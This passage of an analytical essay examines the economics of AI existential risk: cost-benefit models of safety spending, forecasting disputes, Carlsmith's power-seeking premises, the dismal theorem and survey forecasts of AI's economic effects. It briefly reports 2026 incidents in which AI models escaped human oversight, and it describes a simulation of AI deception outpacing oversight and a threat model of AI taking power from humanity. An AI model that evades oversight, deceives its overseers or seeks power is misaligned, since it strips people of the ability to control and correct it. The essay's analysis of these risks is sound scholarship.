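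The argument that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer also assumes that someone can decide for everyone. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner treated risk policy as a single collective decision. Rival states may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. This objection seems right for AI, where much of the pressure to move quickly comes from competition.

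### The value of a statistical life

To decide how much to spend on safety, economists start from what people pay to avoid small risks. Workers earn more for dangerous jobs, for example, and people buy smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. Suppose 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for that sum. American agencies use about the same figure when they set safety rules.

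We can apply the figure to AI by multiplying it by the reduction in risk. Suppose everyone faces a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe over the next twenty years, and a policy would halve it. That cut of half a percentage point is worth 0.005 × $10 million = $50,000 to each person, or $2,500 a year over the twenty years. The results for other starting risks are as follows.

| Risk over twenty years | Value of halving it, per person | Per person per year | For 340 million Americans, per year |
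|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $500 | $25 | $8.5 billion |
| 1% | $50,000 | $2,500 | $850 billion |
| 10% | $500,000 | $25,000 | $8.5 trillion |

Each row uses the same policy and the same value of life, but the answers differ a thousandfold because the probability differs. Economists have to take that probability from other experts, whether or not those experts are reliable.

The method also works badly for large risks. Average consumption in the United States was about $56,000 a person in 2023, and $25,000 a year is nearly half of that. Removing a 10 per cent risk entirely would be worth $1 million to each person, which most people don't have and could not borrow. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk won't pay a thousand times as much to avoid a risk a thousand times larger, because each extra dollar given up hurts more than the last. The bottom row shows that such a danger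 would justify drastic action, but no government could use the figure as a budget.

Chevalier raises two further objections. Multiplying $10 million by the population assumes that people consider extinction exactly as bad as the same number of separate deaths, which may not be true. The figure also comes from cases such as car safety, where the people who pay get most of the protection, whereas the whole world would share protection from an AI catastrophe. As a test, she looks at American spending on asteroid defence, which also guards against extinction and protects the whole world. She puts the cost at about $3 billion and guesses that the spending halved the danger. She infers that the United States spent as if an American life were worth around $0.75 million, a tenth of the figure she takes as Jones's benchmark.

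Her estimate shows what Congress was willing to pay, which may differ from what it should have paid. Americans seem to want the protection, since only 9 per cent of adults in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should not monitor and defend against asteroids. People may also find it hard to judge spending on a danger with odds of one in hundreds of thousands. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that governments will spend as much as a cost-benefit calculation supports. Chevalier also found almost no spending outside the United States and Europe.

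### How much should a country spend?

Jones built the best-known model of how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States lost about 4 per cent of GDP because people cut back their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many AI researchers think the risk from AI is at least as large, so he suggests a similar effort to reduce it might be worthwhile.

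The comparison with Covid-19 is loose. Jones himself notes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 per cent to be the right amount. If we take the comparison literally, spending 4 per cent of GDP to avoid a 0.3 per cent risk corresponds to spending about 13 per cent of one year's GDP to avoid a 1 per cent risk, or 1.3 per cent a year for ten years. The value of a statistical life gives a much higher figure, since avoiding a 0.3 per cent risk would be worth $30,000 a person, about 35 per cent of a year's GDP. Lashkari adds that the deaths and costs of Covid-19 were fairly clear, whereas it is uncertain what an AI catastrophe would be and what a government would buy to prevent it.

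In Jones's model, a typical person has an income *y* and chooses how much of it, *x*, to spend on reducing the risk. The rest is consumption. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity either dies out, with probability *δ*, or survives for good. More spending lowers *δ* but leaves less to enjoy now. The person should keep spending until the pleasure lost by giving up one more dollar equals the resulting drop in the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the life still to come. Jones rearranges this condition into

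*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of remaining life, *v*, is measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 if a life is valued at $10 million and a year's consumption at $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

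In his full calculation, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1 per cent risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would reduce the risk to 0.75 per cent. If people care only about their own lives, he finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. If they also value one future generation as large as the present one, the share rises to 29.5 per cent.

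Since all these inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he thought reasonable. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP in the selfish case and 18.4 per cent in the altruistic one. (Leigh quotes a figure above 8 per cent as the selfish baseline, but it is the selfish average from these simulations.) In a third of the selfish simulations, the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones concludes more modestly that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considered.

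The baseline result is inconsistent with the value of a statistical life used to derive it. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or roughly $134,000 per American. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that cut of a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person, so the cost is four times the benefit.

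The cause seems to be a mismatch in time units. The model counts the protection from ten years of spending, but it compares the value of life with the loss of only one year's consumption. If the lost consumption is counted for all ten years, the first dollar of safety spending buys only about 40 cents' worth of protection at Jones's baseline values, so the best amount to spend is zero. The formula's rough estimate falls from 1.8 to 0.18 per cent of GDP a year, which is still about $56 billion. The simulation averages come from the same model, so they are probably far too high as well.

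This doesn't show that safety spending is wasteful. Jones chose the effectiveness figure without data, for a programme on a scale no country has tried. The first few billion dollars would probably reduce the risk much more per dollar than the last few trillion, because a sensible government would fund the most promising work first.

It is more useful to ask how effective a particular programme would have to be. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending $100 billion, about a third of 1 per cent of GDP, is straightforward to justify. That spending breaks even if it cuts the chance that everyone dies by 0.003 percentage points. If the risk is 1 per cent, the programme has to remove only about 0.3 per cent of it, which seems achievable, but if the risk is 0.01 per cent, it has to remove nearly 30 per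 cent, and nobody knows whether money could do that. Jones's case for spending much more than at present is therefore reasonable for anyone who accepts a risk near 1 per cent, but his percentages of GDP should not be used as targets.

### A case that does not depend on future generations

Longtermists, who focus on humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think it is too much to expect a democracy to act on this argument. If the loss of future people outweighs everything else, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, but voters would throw out a government that did so. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, like that used for road safety, already supports spending far more on reducing the risk than governments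 do now.

Their calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they use published estimates to put the risk at about 1.85 per cent over ten years. They then propose precautions that would cost less than $400 billion and, they assume, cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At the lowest official value of $7 million a life, this is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting for ten years at a severe rate of 7 per cent a year.

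The programme passes the cost-benefit test, and about 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley regard a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk as more realistic, which makes the benefits over five times the costs. If the calculation also uses a more standard value of life and discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

The estimate of how much the programme would reduce risk is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That seems a low bar for the programme as a whole. But of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, nearly $300 billion is for defence against pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The programme could pass even if the AI spending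 achieved nothing, so the test is of little use for judging that spending.

A programme with a good average return can also include wasteful spending. Suppose that the first $100 billion produced $500 billion of the benefits and the other $300 billion produced only $146 billion. The programme would still be worth more than it cost, but a government should fund only the first part. Budget decisions depend on the marginal value of spending, meaning what the next dollar achieves. Estimating this for AI safety would require evidence about how much a particular test, research project or inspection reduces the risk, which neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley have.

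### How much risk are the benefits worth?

Besides spending on safety, a government can delay AI or refuse to develop it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for the very fast growth that advanced AI might bring. They find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and may prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk can't be eliminated.

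How much extinction risk a planner would accept for greater wealth depends mainly on how much people gain from becoming very rich. Economists describe this gain with a utility function, which gives people's welfare at each level of consumption. Suppose people now consume ten times what they need to survive. On one formula in Growiec and Prettner's range, welfare is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. Welfare today is then 0.9, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 1, so a planner would accept at most a 10 per cent risk of extinction, even for unlimited riches. If welfare instead grows with the logarithm of consumption, it has no ceiling, and the same planner would accept up to a 75 per cent risk for a thousandfold rise in consumption.

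Growiec and Prettner prefer utility functions with an upper limit because most estimates of individual risk aversion support them. They admit that these estimates come from ordinary choices about money and may not show how humanity should weigh risks to its survival. They also worry that the decision will fall to a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks.

They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety research. Their analysis doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a planner willing to pay a lot to reduce risk still has to find research that reduces it.

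Their planner gains from AI only through higher consumption, but the most important benefits of AI may be medical. In a 2024 paper, Jones considered a similar gamble, in which AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People with logarithmic utility should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent, though with more realistic risk aversion the limit falls to 2 per cent or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, even quite cautious people should accept a risk of about 25 per cent, because a person who would otherwise die of cancer has less to lose from the gamble.

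This is the strongest economic argument against delaying AI, but it is weaker against a short delay than against a permanent ban, because a short delay only postpones the benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could halve that number at once, a year's delay would mean 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If AI prevented only one death in twenty, a reduction of about 0.04 points would be enough. Most people who die in a given year are old, so counting years of life instead of lives would lower these thresholds further.

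Jones's calculation also treats extinction as a large number of individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner suggest humanity should be more cautious than an individual, because a person who takes a fatal risk may leave children behind, while an extinct species leaves no descendants.

How long people would wait for safer AI may also depend on their age and health. A person of eighty with cancer might rationally want AI as soon as possible, while a healthy person of twenty might prefer to wait ten years for a safer version. Jones's model leaves out this conflict because the same typical person pays for safety, benefits from growth and faces the danger. A similar problem arises between countries. Chevalier notes that estimates of the value of a statistical life are about half as large in Europe as in the United States, mostly in line with income. An international analysis that used each country's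 own figure would count a European death as about half an American death, and a death in a poor country as much less.

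## Can AI risk be measured well enough for cost-benefit analysis?

The economic case for spending heavily on AI safety depends on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which economists have to take from others. Gilson quotes Jones as saying that nobody has to believe in a 90 per cent chance of doom, because even a 1 per cent chance would justify economically large action. This argument doesn't settle whether anyone has good grounds for believing that the chance is even 1 per cent.

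Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has measured this risk well enough to justify policy. The two Princeton computer scientists don't object to academics forecasting extinction or to companies using such forecasts privately, but they do object to governments relying on them. In their view, a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government that stopped developers from publishing model weights would have to explain to the people made worse off how it arrived at its probability of extinction.

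### Where a probability could come from

An insurer can justify a driver's premium by pointing to the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. The insurer has some choice about which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change the estimate by only about 20 per cent. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these involved people building a machine more intelligent than themselves or losing control of it.

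The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI models escaped human oversight, are closer to an extinction-level loss of control than anything available when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. They could become a reference class for small losses of control. Forecasters can't extrapolate from them to extinction, because nobody knows how much rarer incidents become as they get worse.

Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact of a kind no human has seen. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls as energy rises, and they use data from nuclear weapons tests to help calculate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin world agriculture. The method works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of calculations that assume a machine will need about as much computation as a human brain to match one. Narayanan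 and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than the ones about asteroids, and the calculations address only when such a machine might arrive, not whether people would keep control of it. Even for nuclear reactors, whose parts engineers understand well, calculated accident risks have sometimes been badly wrong.

A government might still trust a forecast based on neither past cases nor a tested model if the forecaster has a good record. This works reasonably well in geopolitics, but on AI the people with good credentials disagree too much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another about existential risks, though few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, but a quarter of them said 12 per cent or more and a quarter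 said 0.25 per cent or less. The median among superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions across many subjects, was 0.38 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good forecasting record can hide a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Yet if the two answered separate sets of questions covering the whole range of probabilities, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the better one would get the better score under a common scoring rule.

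This overstates the problem. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1 per cent, about a thousand questions would be enough. A person who gives a 1 per cent chance to each of a thousand unrelated events should see about ten of them happen, and if none do, that person has clearly overstated the risks. A well-designed tournament could therefore identify people who habitually overstate small risks. But it could not show that a forecaster is good at judging the risk of extinction from AI, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another.

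Forecasters may also share a bias. People who find AI alarming are more likely to join the small communities that estimate its risks, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this pushes the estimates up. They also point out that scoring rules heavily penalise forecasters who give almost no chance to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster will give a higher number to avoid that penalty. This second point is weaker. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or one in a million, the best expected score comes from answering about 1 per cent, the average of the two, which is also the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

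A cost-benefit analysis needs an estimate of how much a policy would change the risk, so even a reliable probability of extinction would not be enough. A commenter on the essay observed that this change is easy to define for asteroids, because the risk is natural and people can only reduce it. AI companies, however, try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that sells, so it is unclear what "no safety effort" would mean. Two forecasters who both give a 3 per cent chance of extinction may be assuming very different amounts of future regulation.

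### Can a government avoid choosing a number?

A legislature has to vote on a law whether or not it trusts the forecasts. In the earlier example of a $40 billion law against a $10 trillion disaster, rejecting the law on cost-benefit grounds makes sense only if it would cut the probability of the disaster by less than 0.4 percentage points. A legislator who votes no and declines to discuss probabilities has still acted as if the reduction were smaller than that.

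The reply is correct, but it yields only an upper or lower limit, and only for people who accept the cost-benefit test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that, whatever the probability is, they vote no because the state lacks a justification it can explain to the public. But people who would die in an AI catastrophe could also reasonably reject the belief that the danger is negligible. Which side should have to prove its case is partly a political question.

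Narayanan and Kapoor take a position on the risk too. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and they want governments to prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

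### Cowen's request for a formal model

Cowen complains instead that people worried about AI have not put their argument in a form that others can test. On the EconTalk podcast in 2023, he said he had asked well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world was supposed to end, and that nobody had produced one in twenty years of serious discussion. He said that Covid-19 and climate change both have models whose assumptions people can examine and whose results they can compare with data.

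*Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, an online forum post, collected several answers. One reader had built a simple simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human wishes, then quickly become less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The reader sent it to Cowen and reported that they both thought it was interesting but not evidence. This seems fair, since the result follows from the programmer's assumptions about deception.

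*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith first circulated in 2021, breaks the argument for this risk into six premises about the period to 2070. It gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise, in simplified form | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Chain so far |
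|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
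| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities, all of them his own judgements. Halving the first five would give an overall estimate of about 0.16 per cent, while using 90, 95, 75, 85, 75 and 95 per cent would give 39 per cent. He later raised his own overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

A chain of premises can also understate the total risk, because it covers only one route to disaster. Three independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each would give a total risk of about 14 per cent. People may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones. For instance, if power-seeking AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, that would probably mean people were bad at controlling it, so the next step would be more likely than it seems today.

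Cowen was wrong that nobody had produced a model, though he may have wanted one that derives the danger from the incentives of companies, governments and AI systems. Economists have since published formal models of AI risk, including the one Jones used to study safety spending, but Jones assumed the size of the danger rather than deriving it. Cowen is still right that no model of AI extinction has passed a test against data. Even so, a chain of premises shows people where they disagree, so one forum reader went too far in calling any modelling at this stage a "pretense of knowledge". Two advisers have little to discuss if they know only that one estimated 5 per cent and the other 0.1 per cent, but if they learn that they differ mainly on the third premise, they can discuss experiments on training.

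Some premises will never have a mathematical model. Epidemiologists can write equations for how a virus spreads, but they have to guess how people will react to it. Physicists understand nuclear fission very well, but no equation predicts whether a particular government will decide to build a bomb. Nobody expects that kind of model for war, so it would be unreasonable to demand one for AI.

### Does uncertainty make alarm less reasonable?

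In March 2023, Cowen argued on his blog that nobody can predict the medium-term or long-term effects of a radical technology. Nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", in the same sense that every other specific future is distant. He also warned that people can argue themselves into alarm, because destroying things is easier than creating them, which makes a story in which everything ends easier to tell than one in which a society slowly adjusts.

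The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), accused Cowen of reasoning that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. Alexander, who put the chance of AI causing extinction at 33 per cent, tried three ways to make the argument work and rejected them all.

Alexander argues that the choice of reference class determines whether a disaster on this scale is so unlikely that only strong evidence should make anyone expect one. The risk looks close to zero if AI is compared with the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed everyone. It looks close to 100 per cent if AI is compared with new human species, because by his account a more intelligent one has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times.

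Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures and so must be unlikely. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Anyone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill us, but a longer list would not make us safer, because the items on it need not be equally likely.

In the last version Alexander describes, a danger should count as zero until somebody proves it. He recalls doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. It was spreading that way, but nobody had yet done the study to show it.

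These replies refute the inference from ignorance to safety. But Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is no better. He says that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, but the result depends on how the possible futures are divided. If they are "extinction" and "survival", extinction is 50 per cent likely. If survival is split into "survival under human control" and "survival under AI control", giving all three futures equal probabilities makes extinction 33 per cent likely. Alexander found the same difficulty in counting the aliens' motives.

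Cowen is right that a detailed account of how AI could kill everyone deserves less weight if equally detailed accounts of survival are merely harder to write. Uncertainty should also make both sides less confident, lowering a 95 per cent estimate of doom and raising a one-in-a-million estimate. But people can find a specific fault in a technology even when its distant effects are hard to predict. In 1950 nobody could have foreseen how nuclear power would affect society, but an engineer could have shown that a particular reactor design might melt down.

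### The dismal theorem

Under some conditions, the worst possible outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis no matter how unlikely they are. Weitzman proved a result of this kind, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

In most cost-benefit analyses, the probability of an outcome falls so quickly as its severity rises that analysts can ignore the most extreme outcomes. Such a distribution has a thin tail. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls more slowly. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and each disaster ten times worse is a hundred times less likely. The expected losses are then $10 billion, $1 billion, $0.1 billion and so on, which add up to about $11 billion. If each disaster ten times worse is only ten times less likely, every step adds another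 $10 billion, and the total is infinite unless there is a limit on the size of the disasters.

Weitzman's theorem works similarly, but with welfare instead of money. An extra dollar matters more to poorer people, so it would be worth an enormous amount in a ruined world. With a fat tail, the probability of such worlds does not shrink fast enough to offset how much more a dollar is worth in them. The calculation then implies that people today should give up almost anything to secure a little more for that future.

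Weitzman argues that ignorance itself makes tails fat. Even if a process has thin tails, scientists have to use past experience to estimate how widely its results vary, and that experience includes few or no extreme cases. They must therefore allow for the possibility of much more variation than they have seen. More data make this less likely but never rule it out.

His example is the eventual warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases. He combined 22 studies, allowed for the gases that a warmer Earth might release, and assumed a 5 per cent chance of warming of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", and later climate research has made such extremes look less likely.

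Weitzman gets a finite answer by limiting the loss, using something like the value of a statistical life but applied to the end of civilisation. The result then depends heavily on that value, which nobody can observe. Climate economists had mainly argued about the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts mark down future gains and losses, but this value can matter more.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about which distributions analysts choose, but concluded that the theorem's conditions do not hold for a wide range of uncertain situations. The expected loss becomes infinite only when there is both a fat tail and unlimited exposure. If no disaster could cost more than $1,000 trillion, the fat-tailed sum above adds up to $40 billion.

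Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, and he wrote in Weitzman (2011) that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technicalities. Nordhaus's objection removes the infinity, but it does not settle how much of a finite total comes from outcomes that nobody has observed.

If an analysis of AI risk counts only living people, the possible loss is limited to everyone alive, but if it counts every person who might ever live, the loss has no obvious limit. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the second approach to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. The dismal theorem implies that an analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes because they are unlikely may leave out most of the expected loss, but it does not help to estimate the probability of an AI disaster.

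### Policies that do not need an agreed probability

A cautious government could follow the maximin rule and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. A person who followed this rule strictly would never cross a road. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, thinks maximin is usually a bad guide to policy. He finds it more attractive when officials cannot assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and preventing that outcome would not impose very high costs or sacrifice very large gains.

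An approval law for AI meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on what it would delay. If the law's worst outcome is a loss of $50 billion, maximin favours it. But if the delayed AI might have stopped a pandemic that kills billions, or if the law would let a more reckless country build the most dangerous system first, the worst case is catastrophic with or without the law, and maximin gives no clear answer.

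Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at the research organisation RAND, is a method for finding a policy that does acceptably well across many possible futures, even if it is the best policy in few of them. Analysts simulate how each policy would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures, find the conditions in which it fails badly, and then try to fix it.

A small invented example shows the idea. The figures are total yearly losses in billions of dollars, including the cost of the policy.

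| Future | No new policy | Incident reporting and more government testing | Approval law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is negligible | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| The danger is serious and the law works | 400 | 150 | 90 |
| The danger is serious and developers move abroad | 400 | 250 | 430 |

One way to compare the policies is by regret, the extra loss from not having chosen the best policy for the future that occurs. Having no policy could cost up to $310 billion more than the best choice, and the approval law up to $180 billion more. Reporting and testing would cost at most $60 billion more, so it is the robust choice. This comparison doesn't require estimating which future is most likely.

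Analysts still have to decide which futures to include in the table. If they added one in which only the approval law prevents extinction, the regret from choosing any other option would be thousands of times larger than any figure above, and the law would be preferred. Leaving that future out amounts to treating it as too unlikely to matter, so people still have to argue about probability when they choose the scenarios.

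Several proposals follow the same reasoning without the simulations. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) advises governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares four hypothetical futures between radical abundance and human extinction. All four assume large benefits from AI but differ in how much damage accidents and misuse do. Jackson argues that the ability to withstand and recover from AI incidents is valuable in all of them, and that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still overtake the winner by suffering less damage. His case is persuasive for power cuts and failed computer systems, but less useful for extinction because recovery would be impossible.

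### Break-even analysis

An analyst can also ask how much a policy would have to achieve to be worth its cost, as in the earlier calculation for $100 billion of safety spending. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger used this approach in an October 2025 RAND report on preparing for AI disasters. According to RAND, they explored what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. The report's scenarios draw on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, and Jackson says their costs range from millions of dollars to billions or more.

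Suppose a rule costs $50 billion a year, and consider only the chance that an AI catastrophe kills all 340 million Americans, a loss of $3,400 trillion at $10 million a life. The rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of that catastrophe by

$50 billion ÷ $3,400 trillion ≈ 0.0000147, or about 1 in 68,000.

People who disagree about the risk can ask whether the rule is likely to achieve that much. The estimates from the 2022 tournament show what each of them would have to believe, assuming the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100.

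| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Whose estimate | Average yearly risk | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | AI experts, start of the highest quarter | 1 in 600 | 0.9% |
| 3% | AI experts, median | 1 in 2,600 | 4% |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, median | 1 in 20,000 | 30% |
| 0.25% | AI experts, top of the lowest quarter | 1 in 31,000 | 46% |

The estimates differ almost fiftyfold, yet the rule could pass a cost-benefit test under any of them. For it to pass, someone who accepts the median AI expert's estimate needs to believe only that approval tests would catch one dangerous model in twenty-five, while someone who accepts the median superforecaster's estimate needs to believe they would catch nearly a third. The second claim is much stronger, and people who test models can help judge it. Anyone who puts the yearly risk below 1 in 68,000 should reject the rule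 on cost-benefit grounds, because even eliminating the risk would be worth less than the rule costs.

A reduction of 1 in 68,000 is a very low threshold, and no experiment could show whether a rule had met it. A supporter of almost any proposal can say that it surely reduces the risk by that much. An opponent can use the same reasoning to defend a $50 billion subsidy for faster AI development, by arguing that it would lead to better vaccines and so cut the yearly risk of an equally deadly pandemic by 1 in 68,000. The rule might also increase the risk by that much if it drove developers to a less careful country, so any such increase has to be subtracted from the reduction.

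The bar looks even lower when many proposals are judged by it. A hundred rules of this kind would cost $5 trillion a year, about a sixth of American GDP, yet each could pass separately. To justify that cost, they would together have to cut the yearly risk by about 1 in 680, nearly four times the entire yearly risk on the AI experts' median estimate. If that estimate is right, most of the rules could not achieve their share of that reduction, but testing them one at a time would not identify which.

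Break-even analysis sets a harder test when the harm is smaller and more frequent. If the same rule, costing $50 billion a year, were meant to prevent incidents costing $5 billion each, it would have to stop ten a year, and officials could check that number against incident records. When only preventing extinction can justify a rule, officials can at least ask how much protection it would add to a cheaper one, such as a $5 billion testing programme. A rule can easily break even and still waste most of the money spent on it.

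## How well do economists and other forecasters judge where AI is going?

People will eventually be able to check forecasts of what AI can do in 2030 or how many people will have jobs, unlike forecasts of extinction. Economists have a reputation for expecting little from AI, and people at AI companies for expecting a great deal. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) compared the two groups' forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

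### Large advances in AI, small changes in the economy

Participants judged which of three scenarios would best match AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

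On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance of being the closest match of the three, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. The chance that everything in the rapid scenario comes true is lower than 14 per cent.

The groups differed little on how fast AI will improve, but more on what very capable AI would do to the economy by mid-century.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | The same, if progress is rapid | Adults in the labour force, 2050 | The same, if progress is rapid |
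|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists' main forecast is close to the American economy's recent growth of about 2.4 per cent a year, but it seems to include some effect from AI. The economists expected growth of only 2.0 per cent a year up to 2030 if AI progress was slow, and eight of nine government and private forecasts for those years were between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent. The main forecast is half a percentage point a year higher, which is a large effect compared with that of most technologies.

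The median economist forecasts that rapid AI progress would raise growth to 3.3 per cent by 2030 and 3.5 per cent by mid-century. That would make the economy about a quarter larger in 2050 than the main forecast implies. The share of adults who have or want a job would fall from 62.6 per cent in early 2025 to 55 per cent in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and much of the rest to an ageing population.

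The economists' most common reason for expecting so little change was that new technologies spread slowly through the economy. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity, because companies had to reorganise their work around them. Other economists pointed to bottlenecks. Power stations, chip factories and data centres take years to build, and work that AI can't do holds up the work it can. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test on patients, an AI that designs it instantly shortens the process by only a fifth. Some economists also expected an ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars to offset part of the gain.

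These reasons explain the forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. By the late 2040s, companies would have had more than fifteen years to adopt systems that, by the survey's definition, work as cheaply and reliably as people. Yet the economists still expected annual growth of only 3.5 per cent, while the AI industry and policy staff expected 5.3 per cent. The staff also expected higher unemployment (8 per cent, compared with the economists' 6) and a smaller share of income for workers (40 per cent, compared with 45). No group's forecast came close to the 30 per cent annual growth that some economists have discussed as a possibility.

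### Do economists underrate AI?

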